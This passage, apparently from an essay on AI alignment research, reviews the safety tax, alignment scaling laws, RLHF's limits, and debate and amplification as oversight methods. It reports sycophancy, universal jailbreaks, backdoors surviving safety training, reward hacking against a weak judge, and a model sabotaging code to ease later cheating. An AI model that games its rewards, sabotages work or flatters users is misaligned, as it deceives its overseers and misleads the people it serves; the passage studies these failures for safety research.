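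The models in these experiments are now very old, and size can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model still lost some ability. More recent work has also found the tax in reasoning models, which became common in 2025 and work through a problem at length before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarizes several 2025 papers on these models. One found that safety training can damage their reasoning, and another got a better tradeoff by using shorter reasoning in the safety examples.

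Researchers were still working on the safety tax in November 2026. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and proposes to avoid it by training on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a computer can check. The size of the tax depends on how it is measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

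Christiano's critic pointed out in 2017 that a new combination of techniques could undo earlier success, and reasoning models are a good example. Developers had a method that barely reduced the performance of large chatbots. They then added a new kind of training, and researchers had to look again for a method that barely reduced performance. People can evidently meet the standard for a particular kind of model, but they may have to meet it again as new kinds are developed.

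### Whether alignment's share shrinks

Christiano's sublinear criterion concerns a trend across systems of many sizes, so low overhead in one model doesn't satisfy it. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) found no earlier paper that had measured this trend directly, and made a first attempt with small, openly available models.

Canale assumes that the effort needed to keep a given risk below a fixed level grows as N^α, where N is the model's size. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model. The table shows what the measured values of α would mean for a model 100 times larger.

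| Problem to correct | Measured α | Effort for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool a text classifier | 0.60 | 16 times as much |
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times as much |
| Risky stated attitudes | 0.48 | 9 times as much |
| Flattery (sycophancy) | 0.89 | 60 times as much |

All four values are below 1, but Canale treats the result for flattery as undetermined because the measurement is too uncertain. For false answers and risky attitudes, the effort also grew faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones. In a fifth test, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training on at most a few hundred examples removed the backdoor when the trainer knew the trigger, but otherwise it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

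It is also debatable whether model size is the right comparison. Christiano wanted alignment to take a shrinking share of a project's resources, and computing usually grows faster than model size. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the model, computing grows roughly with the square of N, so even an α of 1.5 would meet the criterion. The criterion is therefore easier to satisfy than the table suggests.

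Canale also proved that fits on small models can underestimate how fast the effort will eventually grow. Suppose a project has 1,000 units of resources and spends 100 on alignment, with 99 going to problems with an α of 0.5 and one to a problem with an α of 1.5. If the budget grows in proportion to the model, alignment's share falls from 10% to 2% when the project is 100 times larger. But when it is 10,000 times larger, the share is back at 10%, and almost all of it goes to the problem that used to take one unit.

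Canale makes no claim about the strongest models, and no company seems to have published alignment's share of its spending over several generations. The few known figures are mixed. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%, while OpenAI reportedly added about 20% for monitoring in 2026. Even complete accounts would be hard to interpret. Leike noted that a company with an expensive model has a reason to put a larger team on aligning it, so spending may rise because the company can afford more, even if the work is no harder.

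### What training on human feedback leaves unsolved

Christiano asked for methods that were secure, scalable and competitive, and RLHF has a much weaker record on security and scalability than on competitiveness. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, reported that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of one of its models because it flattered users so much. Within a week or two of testing, his team also found universal jailbreaks for both Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are instructions that get around a model's safeguards on any topic. Anthropic's researchers found that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it sabotaged code in ways that would make later cheating easier.

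The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more hopeful about the trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, writing in early 2026 that models were becoming more aligned on several measures as they became more capable. This agrees with the falling audit scores that Rinehart cited. Barak added that developers had kept improving alignment after models passed the point where people could reliably supervise them, partly by using models to monitor one another. But he thought alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and he listed dishonesty, cheating for reward and vulnerability to attack as unsolved problems. Unreleased models hacked Hugging Face a few months later.

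A Google DeepMind experiment shows why RLHF may not scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used RLAIF, which is RLHF with an AI in place of the human judge. They trained a model to solve math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model soon surpassed its judge and learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

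The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers and kept them out of training. A company that trains a model to write research plans has no correct answers to check against, so higher rewards would look like progress. Christiano had worried about the same thing in his 2018 benchmark.

RLHF is therefore good evidence that researchers can produce a competitive alignment method, but not much evidence about whether a method can have all three properties at once. Christiano never thought it showed that one could. He expected simple versions to fail once people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI's actions, or once a single action could do irreparable harm before anyone corrected it. He wanted RLHF in place so that researchers could start on those problems.

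### Sorting proposals in advance

Christiano's main argument for a strict standard was that researchers can easily tell whether a proposal is plausibly competitive. RLHF is a difficult case for this claim because it took an experiment to show that the method was practical. Christiano recalled in 2023 that, before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

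Even experiments could have misled researchers. Anyone who had tried RLHF only on Anthropic's small models would have found a severe alignment tax and might well have given up. Bai et al. warned about this in a footnote. Researchers who applied the 2017 definition literally would have rejected InstructGPT because it fell behind on translation.

The standard did steer researchers towards methods that could be added to whatever developers were already building. That proved useful when developers turned from game-playing agents to language models, because the same basic method worked for both. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still takes this approach. It adds synthetic documents to a model's ordinary training data, which requires no new algorithm, and reports only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities. The paper predicts that developers will prefer safety techniques that are simple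 to add and do little damage to performance.

Christiano also helped develop two more ambitious methods, iterated amplification and debate, but neither has become routine. In amplification, a person and a team of assistants train the next assistant. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the method was meant to compete with unaligned AI at any level of ability.

One step is to combine unreliable assistants into a reliable team. If each of 11 copies is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right almost 99% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a vote much less helpful. Running 11 copies also takes much more compute than running one, so a single new assistant then has to learn to do what the team did. Nobody had worked out how to keep the team aligned as it became more capable, or how to get an assistant to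 explain its reasoning in terms its supervisors could follow.

Christiano hoped to have a first prototype of iterated amplification with language models by about the end of 2018, and later said his schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues still listed the method among proposals for supervising advanced AI, and no leading developer seems to have announced that it trains its main models this way. Developers do commonly use some parts of the method. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that they often train models on feedback from other models.

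Debate has made more progress. One AI proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge who may know less than either decides who is right. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single model learned to argue both sides. The table shows each method's best accuracy on new problems.

| Training signal | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
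| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas accuracy with the judge alone declined. This stability is valuable because a company without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The method also had drawbacks. Half the training examples went to teaching the critic, and the researchers had to cut each learning step to a quarter of its size to keep training stable, so the model took longer to reach its best accuracy. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which would be a serious handicap on harder tasks.

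Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debate on code and logic and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that further rounds added almost nothing. The researchers called debate "not a complete safety story" and recommended checking first that the critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes.

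Training models with debate, as Kenton and colleagues did, is still uncommon in public research. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* predicts that companies will increasingly do it as tasks become too hard to supervise directly, and warns that models may become persuasive faster than they become accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what else researchers would need before debate could support a convincing argument that a very capable system is safe. They would need to guarantee that the models explore enough possible behavior during training, and to find a way to handle long arguments whose flaws are too well hidden for an honest debater to find.

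Christiano may have sorted these proposals well despite the slow progress. Debate needs models that are good at finding mistakes, and such models hardly existed in 2018. Companies also had little use for debate while people could still check most answers themselves. But people couldn't tell from the standard which of the methods would be ready first, or that two of them would still be under study eight years later.

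### Whether companies would have used RLHF anyway

RLHF is a clear case of developers using a method that met the standard. But it was so useful that its adoption hardly tests the forecast. Its usefulness also makes it hard to know how much credit the standard deserves, since an engineer with no interest in alignment would also have wanted to spend less on human feedback.

Bai and his co-authors found that the goals of helpfulness and safety can conflict in RLHF. They collected separate judgments of which answers were more helpful and which were more harmful. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other. Language models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into giving harmful answers. A company interested only in sales could have adopted the helpfulness training and been much less thorough about the safety training.

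Christiano thought that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. In 2023 he argued that it hadn't yet made much difference to profits, since training a model to imitate good conversations worked almost as well. He said starting early let researchers get to the harder problems sooner.

One critic disagreed, arguing that no other company focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF program between the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. The critic also cited Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023 that insulted and threatened some users. It had apparently been trained on conversations in the ordinary way, without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might simply have trained Sydney badly, since it also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

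If the critic is right, companies might have gone without RLHF for years, so the researchers who developed it made a real difference. But they would also be responsible for more of its effect on the race to build powerful AI.

### What following the standard gave up

The most direct loss from the standard would be a better safety method that nobody developed because it looked too expensive. Such a loss can't be observed, but the field never worked only on competitive methods. MIRI spent years on an approach that ignored the standard and didn't produce an alternative that developers could use. One failed program is weak evidence, especially since MIRI kept most of its results private.

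People have argued much more about the loss of time. A method that developers want to use makes AI more valuable, which attracts more investment. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Christiano's critic thought ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of additional investment into AI, mostly because of RLHF, and had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race.

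Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by only a few days. Anthropic's widely discussed delay in 2026 was six weeks. These figures are very rough, but by the critic's estimate, a single product built with a method from safety research sped up AI by more than that delay slowed it down.

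Christiano accepted part of the criticism. He told Patel that alignment is one of the things that make AI work, so progress on it contributes to every other harm AI can do, including letting an authoritarian government replace people who might refuse orders with obedient machines. He thought the attention ChatGPT drew to AI had probably been harmful on balance, though less harmful than a general acceleration, because it also got governments to start preparing. He expected that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a year, a later model would have caused the same excitement with less time left to respond.

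He still thought the work was worth doing, because he expected alignment research to reduce the risk of an AI takeover considerably before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He thought leaving AI unreliable so that fewer people would use it was one of the least efficient ways to gain time, and he would have preferred limits on computing power or on the most capable models. He also conceded that someone who worried less about takeover and more about other dangers could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

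Christiano's defense depends on what comes after RLHF. He wrote in 2023 that RLHF research isn't automatically alignment research, and that people should be able to say which important failure their work addresses. Making a chatbot more polite would no longer qualify, but getting a model to correctly answer questions its supervisors can't check would. Kenton and colleagues were working on that problem with their 150-word critic.
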